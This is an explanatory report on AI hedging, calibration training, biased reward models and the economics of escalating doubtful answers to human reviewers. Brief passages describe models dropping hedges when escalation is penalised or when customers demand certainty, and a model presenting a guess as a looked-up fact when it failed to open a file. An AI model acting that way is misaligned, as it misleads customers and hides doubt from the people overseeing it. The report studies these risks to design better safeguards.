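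| Sampling agreement | Text only | About ten more answers, plus comparing them | 0.67–0.82 | Misses errors that the model repeats every time |
| Internal accuracy probe | Open weights and checked answers for training | Near zero once trained | Not tested on SimpleQA | Unavailable for rented models, and tested only on small ones |

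## How training and prompts change when a model hedges

Instructing Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge made its wording a good guide to its errors, but the same instruction made almost no difference to how well GPT-5's wording indicated its errors. The most likely reason is that the models were trained differently. Once a language model has learned to continue text, its developer has it answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If hedged answers get lower scores, the model will hedge less, no matter how unsure it is.

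Most of the scoring that researchers have examined penalizes hedging. Researchers have also trained models to report their confidence more honestly, which clearly improved the confidence models state as numbers but improved their wording less. These methods tend to fail when the training includes too few examples of low confidence. Prompts also affect hedging, and a customer's tone alone can remove most of the hedges from an answer.

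### When hedging pays

Depending on the reward, training can lead a model to hedge never, nearly always, or in proportion to its doubt. The scoring rules below illustrate this, but they are not any company's actual reward. In each, p is the chance that the model's answer is right, and we assume that training finds the wording with the highest average score.

Suppose a model is trained to maximize a score that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts 0.02 points for any hedge because raters find hedges slightly irritating. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average without a hedge and p − 0.02 with one. The model therefore learns never to hedge, even on an answer with a 10% chance of being right. A smaller penalty would have the same effect, because a hedge earns no credit when the answer is wrong.

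Now suppose a plain wrong answer loses 1 point. A hedged wrong answer scores 0, and a hedged right answer earns 1 − h, where h is the cost of hedging something that was true. The average scores are

plain answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

hedged answer: p(1 − h)

If p is the chance that an answer is right and h is the penalty for hedging a right answer, hedging gives a higher expected score when p(1 − h) > 2p − 1, or p < 1/(1 + h). With h at 0.05, the model hedges whenever p is below about 95%. An answer about the home charger with a 90% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.80 if stated plainly and 0.855 with a "probably".

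| Cost of hedging a right answer (h) | The model hedges when p is below |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 1.00 | 50% |

The penalty for errors matters just as much. If a plain wrong answer loses L points, the threshold becomes L/(L + h). With h at 0.25, raising L from 1 to 5 moves the threshold from 80% to 95%. A developer who penalizes confident errors heavily and hedging lightly could therefore produce a model that hedges on almost every question from an insurer's customers, which would send almost every answer to the clerk.

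Under both rules the best policy is a cut-off, so a hedge can reveal only which side of it the answer falls on. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts, rewards a full report. The model states a probability q that its answer is right, and its penalty is (q − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

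The last term, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on the number the model states. The other term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model gets the lowest average penalty by stating its true chance of being right. At p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70% and 0.2725 if it states 95%.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the distance between q and y, the average penalty would be p + q(1 − 2p), which falls as q rises whenever p is above one half. The model would then do best by claiming 100% confidence in every answer that was more likely right than wrong. The Brier score is one of several proper scoring rules, the statistical term for scores under which a model does best on average by reporting its true confidence.

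The same score could guide word choice if each word had a fixed value. Suppose "probably" counts as 70%, "almost certainly" as 95% and a plain statement as 100%. The model scores best by choosing the wording whose value is closest to p, so it should switch from "probably" to "almost certainly" at 82.5% and drop the hedge only above 97.5%. A perfectly honest model with this vocabulary would hedge most of its answers. The insurer would have to escalate on "probably" but not on "almost certainly", because escalating on every hedge would send nearly everything to the clerk.

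### Raters, reward models and judges

Developers have relied heavily on human preferences to train chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer raters would choose. The chat model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedges, the reward model can learn to score hedged answers lower, and the chat model can then learn to hedge less.

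In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this dislike of hedging at each stage of training in models available in 2023. In the GPT-3 family, the versions without RLHF hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the version with RLHF expressed certainty more often than it hedged. The researchers also used an open reward model to score openings such as "I think it's" in reply to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored −1.86.

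The human raters had a much milder preference against hedging. In the datasets behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Some of this small gap may be justified, because the comparison doesn't control for the quality of the answers, and the hedged ones may have been worse in other ways. But correctness could not have affected the reward model's scores, because it scored openings with no answer attached.

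More recent reward models have the same fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the reward model from Zhou and colleagues' study and four newer ones, among them the leader of a public ranking. They took right and wrong answers to questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and worded each one in two ways: "The answer is ..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". A sensible reward model that can do the task should score the four versions in this order:

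right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, the reverse of the intended order. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, the models' accuracy in picking the right one fell by 22.6% on average. A chat model trained on such scores gains by dropping the hedge whether or not its answer is right, much as it would if every hedge carried a small penalty.

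Fein and colleagues also found a partial repair that needs no retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result is a direction d that represents hedging. Before the model computes a score, they remove the part of its activations a that lies along d:

corrected a = a − s(d · a)d

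where s sets the strength of the correction and is normally 1. After this change, all five models penalised hedges less. They still scored direct answers higher on questions where they could tell right from wrong, and they scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

The correction is less reliable for explicit confidence labels. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well each reward model's highest-scoring label correlated with whether the answer was correct. A full-strength correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where a half-strength correction left it unchanged. Developers would therefore have to tune the strength for each reward model. The study tested only reward models, so it is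 still unknown whether a chat model trained on the corrected scores would hedge in better places.

Language models that grade other models' answers, often called judges, show a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on answers to which the researchers had added common hedges without changing the content. In one task, the judge received a question, a reference answer and GPT-4's answer, and decided whether GPT-4's answer was right. The table covers only answers that people had marked as right.

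| Judge | Accepted when plain | Accepted when hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Llama 3 70B seems almost unaffected by hedges here, but it did badly when it had to choose the better of two answers. It preferred the outputs of a stronger GPT model to those of a weaker one 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's outputs without changing the facts, that share fell to 22.8%. Some penalty is fair, since a needless "I'm not sure" makes a correct answer less useful. But this penalty was large enough to reverse the judge's overall preference, so an insurer that used it to compare two assistants could end up buying the less accurate one.

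People given the same task as the judges in the table were almost as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain ones (87.3%). This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding about raters, because the people in the later study had a reference answer and only had to check for a match, whereas preference raters choose the answer they like better, often with no easy way to verify either. A developer who doesn't want raters to penalize hedges could therefore give them the correct answer, at least for questions that have one.

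### Training with an honest score

Several groups have replaced the preference score with one that rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds the Brier score into training. The model answers a question and then writes "Confidence:" followed by a number from 0 to 100. It assigns a probability to each of the 101 possible numbers, and the training penalty is the average of their Brier penalties, weighted by those probabilities. If the answer is wrong and the model had a 90% chance of writing 99 and a 10% chance of writing 5, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.99² + 0.1 × 0.05², or about 0.88. Training reduces the penalty by moving probability towards the lower number.

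Li and colleagues prove that the penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to p, its true chance of being right. This follows from the Brier derivation above, because each number's average penalty grows with its squared distance from p. The method needs only a record of which answers were right, not an estimate of p. Training used 2,000 questions and took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table gives averages over five question sets, one of which resembled the training questions.

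| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Calibration improved more than discrimination, and an AUROC below 0.7 is still a modest basis for escalation. Some individual results were worse than the averages, such as Ministral's on StrategyQA, where its confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 after training, hardly better than chance.

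In the test most relevant to a hedge trigger, Li and colleagues trained Llama to express its uncertainty only in numbers, then asked it to do so in words. It wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", and GPT-4o converted each answer's wording to a percentage. The hedges had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the untrained model's hedges and 0.67 for the trained model's numbers. This suggests that training on numbers can also improve hedges. But the test covers only one small model, and GPT-4o may have rated some hedges as more doubtful because it recognized that the answer was wrong.

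Li and colleagues also ran an experiment close to escalation, with a stronger model in place of a human. They sent the 100 to 400 answers in which Llama had the least confidence to GPT-4o for correction. For the same number of answers sent, final accuracy was up to 9.3% higher on one question set and 5.5% higher on another when they chose the answers by the trained model's confidence rather than the untrained model's.

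An insurer that rents its model can't retrain it, but could train a small open model to rate the rented model's answers. Li and colleagues tried this with Llama as the rater and GPT-4o as the rented model. On average, calibration improved and AUROC rose from 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence to 0.63 for Llama's ratings. About three quarters of the AUROC gain came from StrategyQA. On the other four question sets the difference was under 0.02, which is probably too little to justify running a second model.

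### Confidence stuck on a few values

A proper scoring rule guarantees that honesty is the best policy, but not that training will find it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show one way it can fail. They sampled answers from three open reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 50%, although many were wrong. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning with the reward

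reward = y − (q − y)²

which adds a point for a right answer to the Brier penalty. By the earlier derivation, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². It is highest when the model picks the answer most likely to be right and then reports its chances honestly, so accuracy and honesty don't compete.

Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its confidence scores among a few values that it used often until their average roughly matched its accuracy, but it had not learned to give wrong answers lower scores than right ones. Of the models in these studies, this one came closest to hedging everything equally, like the constant 70% score in the ten-answer example.

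The cause is that reinforcement learning adjusts the model only through what it tries. For each number the model could state, the push that training gives it is

push = chance of stating the number × (its average reward − the model's average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and a model states its confidence as 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and as 30% in the other. The honest number earns far more reward, but training's push towards it is only about 0.004 because the model so rarely states it. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. The penalty in *ConfTuner* has the same mathematical form, which may partly explain why Qwen2.5 improved less than the other two models in that paper.

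The trained model's confidence also changed little with the difficulty of the questions. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy dropped by 39.1% but average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. On separate test questions, though, the trained model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the original's did, with an average AUROC of 0.82 against 0.72 in mathematics and 0.69 against 0.66 in general reasoning. The method therefore has some value, though the stall that Wang and colleagues saw during training limits it.

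Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.6, so right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. They then select training examples so that every target value appears equally often. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns the confidence targets from all the answers but learns the reasoning only from the right ones, so it doesn't copy mistakes.

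| Qwen3-8B | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, general reasoning | ECE, general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The middle rows show the risk of relying on calibration alone. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning nearly halved the calibration error on general reasoning, but its AUROC fell below the untrained model's. All the training questions were mathematical, and the insurer's questions are further from mathematics than most of the general tests were, so its results will probably be closer to those in the right-hand columns, at best.

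Wang and colleagues repeated the training with the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers. The full procedure then reached an AUROC of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.68 in general reasoning, so the words carried less information than the numbers had. With only three levels, many answers of different quality get the same label.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a simpler version of the same failure. Cacioli published the plan and the rule for judging success before running the experiment, which makes the negative result hard to dismiss. The model was Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model false answers,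 Cacioli planned to keep only questions whose most common answer was right.

That precaution ruined the experiment because it removed 893 questions, including almost all those with low targets, which left hardly any examples of doubt to train on. After training, the model's AUROC had dropped from 0.55 to 0.51 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and it stated near-maximum confidence slightly more often.

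Cacioli then put the excluded questions back. This change was not in the plan, so others need to repeat the result. AUROC rose to 0.77 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.50, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. The model trained on unshuffled targets now gave only two confidence levels, 5% on 494 questions and 95% on 498. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time in the low group and 77.1% in the high group.

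Two levels are a poor forecast but enough for a yes-or-no trigger. Escalating the low group would send about half the answers to a clerk and leave about 114 errors among the rest. The untrained model made 428 errors in 1,000 answers, so escalating a random half of its answers would have left about 214. If the clerk can correct the escalated answers, the trained model leaves far fewer errors even though it makes more to begin with. An operator who couldn't review half the answers could escalate fewer only by picking at random within the low group.

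### Training hedges to match the model's own doubt

The methods above aim at accuracy, while *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) aims at faithfulness to the model's intrinsic confidence. The model attaches a confidence score to each sentence, and its reward depends mainly on how closely that score matches sampling agreement. Smaller parts of the reward are for correct answers and ordinary calibration.

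The "metacognitive" addition asks the model to predict what share of its sentences will have a well-matched number. If the prediction is F and the true share is G, then

Z = 1 − (F − G)²

and training multiplies the faithfulness credit of better-than-average answers by 1 + Z. A perfect prediction doubles the credit. A model that predicts 0.9 when the truth is 0.5 still gets a factor of 1.84, so all but the worst predictions nearly double it. Some of the benefit could therefore come simply from giving faithfulness more weight, and not from the model learning to judge itself.

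A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then turns the numbers into hedges. It receives a list of phrases suited to each sentence's number and rewrites the answer to include them. The table shows averages over ten question sets. Faithfulness is scored on a refined version of the 0-to-1 scale described earlier.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
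|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Earlier fine-tuning method | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The gains are large, and the hedged versions keep almost all of them. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, both with the *MetaFaith* prompt. The earlier fine-tuning method lowered Qwen's accuracy by 17 points, and plain reinforcement learning left Qwen slightly less faithful than no training. Liu and colleagues trained on the examples on which the model rated its own faithfulness highest and lowest. With randomly chosen examples instead, Qwen's accuracy fell to 23%.

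These scores don't show whether hedging is a reliable trigger for escalation, because a faithful model still states a wrong answer without hedging if it gives that answer consistently. The two-step design also makes the hedge unnecessary as a trigger. The system produces the number before it writes the hedge, so a program can compare the number with a threshold directly and leave the hedge for the customer to read.

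### What happens if escalation costs the model points

Companies often want fewer cases to reach a human, and one might build that aim into training. Take the rule under which a plain error loses 1 point and a hedged right answer earns 1 − h, and subtract a further e points whenever a hedge sends the answer to a clerk. The hedged answer now earns p(1 − h) − e, and hedging pays only when

p < (1 − e)/(1 + h)

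With h at 0.25, the model hedges when its confidence is below 80% if escalation carries no penalty, below 64% if the penalty is 0.2 points, and below 40% if it is 0.5. With a penalty of 1 point, it never hedges. The escalation rate would fall as the penalty rose. A manager watching only that rate would see an improvement, even though more doubtful answers would be reaching customers without a hedge.

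This risk is an inference from the incentives. The training experiments described here reward accuracy, calibration or faithfulness, and none penalizes the model for sending a case to a person. But the inference assumes only that training increases whatever it rewards. Reward models that give hedged answers lower scores already seem to have had a similar effect by accident. An insurer that fine-tunes its own assistant can reduce the risk by using a proper scoring rule for stated confidence and keeping the escalation rate out of the reward. It can then control the clerk's workload by moving the escalation threshold, without changing the confidence the model reports.

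### Hedging on request

Prompts alone can change hedging a great deal. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions. With a basic prompt, 5% of answers contained an expression of certainty or doubt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 16%, and asking the models to express their certainty raised it to 65%.

Much of that extra wording expressed confidence. Across all the prompts that asked for reasoning or certainty, 20% of answers contained a phrase like "I'm certain" and 14% contained a hedge. Answers with confident phrases were right only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers, so the wording carried some information about accuracy, but confidence was a poor guarantee of it. Because asking for "your certainty level" can produce confident phrases instead of hedges, an operator who wants hedges should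 ask the model to hedge when it is unsure.

The customer's phrasing can undo such an instruction. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a study by a high-school student, put 100 questions to GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three tones. One version invited caveats, one was the bare question, and one added "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o mini then graded all 900 answers for hedging on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (dominated by doubt).

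| Type of question | Caveats invited | Bare question | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Matters of fact | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The grading was rough, with a human rater giving the same score on 67 of 100 sampled answers and coming within one point on 92, but the effect is far too large for grading error to explain. It is also less surprising than it looks, because "no maybes" is close to an outright ban on hedges. The study didn't measure accuracy, and its factual questions were easy, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, so the zero in the last column doesn't show that the models dropped hedges they needed. On harder questions they might have kept some.

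An insurance customer with a wrecked car may well type "just tell me, am I covered for a rental, yes or no". If the assistant complies, its answer contains no hedge and doesn't go to the clerk. This makes a check least likely for the customers who are most likely to act on the answer immediately. The insurer can test for this by sending the same questions in a calm and an impatient tone and comparing how often each version triggers escalation. If the rates differ, it could ask for the model's confidence in a separate query that leaves out the customer's demand.

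One answer in the study still expressed doubt. Asked whether eating meat is ethical, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a flat no, then added that this was misleading because it had removed the qualifiers on request. A program that scanned only the opening sentence would have missed that doubt.

### Obstacles left unmentioned

Besides leaving out how confident it is, a model can fail to mention an obstacle that kept it from doing the work. Suppose the insurer's assistant tries to open a customer's policy, finds no file, and answers from what policies usually contain. "Your policy pays for a rental car during repairs" would then be a guess worded as if the assistant had looked it up. The answer contains no hedge to trigger escalation, and telling the model to hedge when uncertain may not help if it is confident about what policies usually contain. A more specific instruction would be to report any document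 it could not open, which doesn't require the model to judge its own confidence. The model might not always follow that instruction, but the insurer's software records whether the file opened, so the software can escalate the case even if the model doesn't report the problem.

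## What escalating on expressed doubt costs and saves

The insurer can tell from a software log that a file failed to open, but most wrong answers leave no such trace. It still has to decide how much doubt justifies a clerk's time, which depends on the ratio of the cost of an uncaught error to the cost of a review. Escalating on hedges is the cheapest policy only when this ratio falls within a limited range. If the ratio is lower, it is cheaper to review nothing, and if it is higher, it is cheaper to review everything.

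### The confidence threshold

Let p be the chance that a draft is right, L the cost of an error that reaches the customer, and c the cost of one review. Assume for now that the clerk always corrects a wrong draft. Sending the draft unchecked costs (1 − p)L on average, while reviewing it costs c whether or not it is right. Reviewing is cheaper when

(1 − p)L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L.

If a review costs £4 and a wrong answer costs £40, the cost ratio L/c is 10, and the insurer should escalate any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right.

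| Cost ratio | Escalate when confidence is below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

Chow (1970) described this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* for pattern recognition systems that can decline to classify an unclear input, which researchers call the reject option. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) extends the rule to a cost of rejection that varies from case to case. For example, a clerk might check a charger question in a minute but need an hour for a disputed claim. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that if clerks also make mistakes, the threshold drops by their error rate.

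Chow's rule only requires knowing whether an answer's chance of being right is above a threshold. If the threshold is 80%, the system sends the answer without escalating whether that chance is 88% or 96%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this point to avoid estimating probabilities at all. This is encouraging for the use of hedges as a trigger, because they express exact probabilities poorly but only have to show which side of the threshold an answer is on.

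But the insurer doesn't choose how much doubt makes the model hedge. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls this threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and says a system is badly built if its operator can't adjust the threshold when the stakes change. A system that escalates whenever the model hedges has this fault, because the model hedges on the same answers even if an error costs twice as much.

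### When a hedge trigger pays

The insurer doesn't know p for each draft, but it can measure how often hedged and unhedged answers are wrong. Call these error rates h and u. Reviewing the hedged answers is cheaper than letting them go if hL > c. Letting the unhedged answers go is cheaper than reviewing them if uL < c. The trigger therefore beats both reviewing nothing and reviewing everything only when

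u < c/L < h.

Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. It hedges on 60 of the wrong answers and 180 of the right ones. The clerk reviews those 240 answers at a cost of 1 unit each and corrects the 60 errors among them. The other 40 errors reach customers.

| Cost ratio | Review nothing | Review everything | Review hedged answers | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 1,000 | 360 | Nothing |
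| 5 | 500 | 1,000 | 440 | Hedged answers |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 640 | Hedged answers |
| 15 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 840 | Hedged answers |
| 30 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,440 | Everything |

Hedged answers are wrong 25% of the time (60 of 240), and unhedged ones 5.3% of the time (40 of 760). Escalating only the hedged answers is therefore the cheapest policy when a missed error costs between 4 and 19 times as much as a review. If a missed error costs 3 times as much, catching the 60 errors saves the equivalent of 180 reviews but requires 240. If it costs 30 times as much, the 40 missed errors cost the equivalent of 1,200 reviews, more than the 1,000 needed to check every answer.

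Doctors apply the same standard to medical tests. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that a test has to do better than both treating every patient and treating none. It cites a model for choosing which men at elevated risk should have a prostate biopsy. Using the model did worse than biopsying all of them, because it underestimated their risk of cancer. Escalating on hedges can likewise do worse than escalating everything if the assistant hedges too rarely.

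Weather forecasters have used this arithmetic for decades to work out who benefits from forecasts. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* compares the saving from a forecast with the saving from a perfect one. In the insurer's example, a perfect trigger would send the clerk only the 100 wrong answers, at a cost of 100. At a cost ratio of 10, that would save 900 compared with escalating every answer or none. The hedge trigger saves 360, or 40% of that.

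That 40% also equals the share of wrong answers that the assistant hedges (60%) minus the share of right answers that it hedges (20%). Richardson shows that this difference is the largest fraction of the possible saving that a yes-or-no signal can achieve, and that the signal achieves it only when c/L equals the overall error rate, here 10%. At a cost ratio of 15, the hedge trigger achieves only 18% of the possible saving.

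The difference also equals twice the AUROC minus one, so the example corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70, close to the 0.68 average for the ten models told to hedge on SimpleQA. GPT-5's hedges scored 0.53 in that test, so a trigger based on them could achieve at most about 6% of the possible saving, even at the best cost ratio.

### What cost ratios look like in practice

Cost ratios vary so much that a trigger suited to one business can lose money in another. Richardson lists estimates from studies of weather-dependent decisions, which convert to cost ratios of about 8 for gritting winter roads, 20 to 50 for protecting orchards, 33 for drying raisins and anywhere from 8 to 100 for loading aircraft fuel. If the raisin growers had a signal as good as the insurer's hedges and faced the same error rate, they would do better to take precautions every time.

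In content moderation, by contrast, a review can be expensive relative to an error. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied models that judge whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. They priced a review by the reviewer's time and an error by the customers the business would expect to lose. A review cost about 64% as much as an error (an error-to-review cost ratio of only 1.6), so escalation saves money only if more than about 64% of the escalated judgements are wrong.

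GPT-4o mini made 150 errors in a test set of about 900 judgements on text posts. With no review, those errors would cost $127. A rule based on token probability escalated 339 judgements, and the reported total cost was $138, more than with no review. A small model trained to predict GPT-4o mini's errors from several signals escalated 148, at a reported cost of $38.

Those reported costs are too low because the published formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. It leaves out the cost of missing the error, then subtracts that amount as well. At the stated prices, 339 reviews alone would cost about $184, more than the reported total. The figures imply that the token-probability rule caught about 102 errors and the trained predictor about 100. Counting each saving once brings the totals to about $224 for the rule and $123 for the predictor.

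| Policy | Escalated | Share of escalated judgements that were wrong | Recalculated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | – | $127 |
| Token probability | 339 | 30% | $224 |
| Trained predictor | 148 | 68% | $123 |

Token probability was a decent signal here, with an AUROC of 0.84, but using it to escalate cost far more than doing nothing. The trained predictor barely cleared the 64% mark and saved almost nothing. A signal that discriminates well enough to be valuable at a cost ratio of 10 can be nearly worthless at 1.6.

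### Why more levels help

A signal with several levels lets each user choose a threshold to suit their own costs. Richardson compares two forecasts of rain five days ahead from the same weather centre. A single yes-or-no forecast helped only users with cost ratios between about 1.7 and 5. A probability forecast, based on many runs of the weather model, helped a much wider range of users, and everyone did better with it than with the yes-or-no one.

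*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar gap for AI forecasts of unusually warm weather one day ahead. The yes-or-no forecast had value for cost ratios from about 2 to 17, while the forecast with probabilities had value from about 1.4 to 100. The two forecasts came from different AI systems, so some of the gap may be due to one system being better.

The insurer could add a level by separating strong hedges from mild ones. Suppose 60 of the 240 hedged answers contain a strong hedge such as "I'm not sure", and 30 of those are wrong. The other 180 contain a mild hedge, and 30 of those are wrong too. At a cost ratio of 3, reviewing only the strongly hedged answers costs 60 for the reviews plus 70 × 3 for the wrong answers left unreviewed, or 270 in total, compared with 300 for reviewing nothing. The useful range of cost ratios now starts at 2 instead of 4.

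Grading the hedges leaves the top of the range at 19, because it adds no information about the 760 unhedged answers. An insurer with a higher cost ratio needs a signal that distinguishes among those answers, such as a stated percentage. Grading also depends on the order of the hedges, which can change from one kind of question to another.

Even a numerical signal can be too coarse. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. They set a target of 76% of final verdicts being right, rather than putting a price on errors. They then looked for the stated-confidence threshold that would meet this target with the fewest reviews, assuming that clinicians resolve 90% of escalated cases correctly. This is reasonable for an organisation that can't price its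 errors, though choosing the target involves a similar judgement.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed humans to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its correct answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no threshold between them met the requirement, so all its cases had to go to a human.

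### When the model changes

A model update can change how often an assistant hedges without anyone at the insurer choosing the change. Suppose an update halves all hedging in the 1,000-answer example, so the assistant hedges on 30 wrong answers and 90 right ones. At a cost ratio of 10, the clerk's reviews cost 120 and the 70 missed errors cost 700. The total rises from 640 to 820, which halves the saving.

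The error rate among unhedged answers has risen from 5.3% to 8%. This lowers the top of the useful range from 19 to about 12.6, so an insurer with a cost ratio of 15 should now review everything. The change could still look like an improvement to the clerk, who sees only the queue, because it is half as long and the share of wrong answers in it is still a quarter.

The trigger can also waste money when the model is more accurate. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and that the assistant still hedges on 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The clerk then reviews 204 answers to catch six errors. At a cost ratio of 10, this policy costs as much as 244 reviews, while reviewing nothing costs as much as 100. The AUROC is still 0.70, but the useful range of cost ratios now runs from 34 to 199.

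Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the general condition for a warning to beat taking no action. Applied to hedges, with s for the share of all answers that are wrong and r for c/L, it is

share of wrong answers hedged ÷ share of right answers hedged > [r ÷ (1 − r)] × [(1 − s) ÷ s].

The left side is 3 both before and after the improvement in accuracy. At a cost ratio of 10, the right side rises from 1 to 11. As errors become rarer, the model has to hedge much more selectively for its hedges to be worth a clerk's attention. A better model may well also hedge on fewer right answers, which would help, but the insurer can't assume this.

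### Asking the model to make the choice

The insurer could instead ask the model whether to send its answer or escalate it, leaving the model to weigh the costs. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight models make this choice. The four main tasks were to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would judge a comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer.

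Each model received a case and a hint about how accurate a simple prediction would be. For example, the hint might be that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had their loans approved. The model made its prediction and then, in a second turn, chose to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy in the hints to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. The last column below converts each threshold to the cost ratio that would justify it.

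| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

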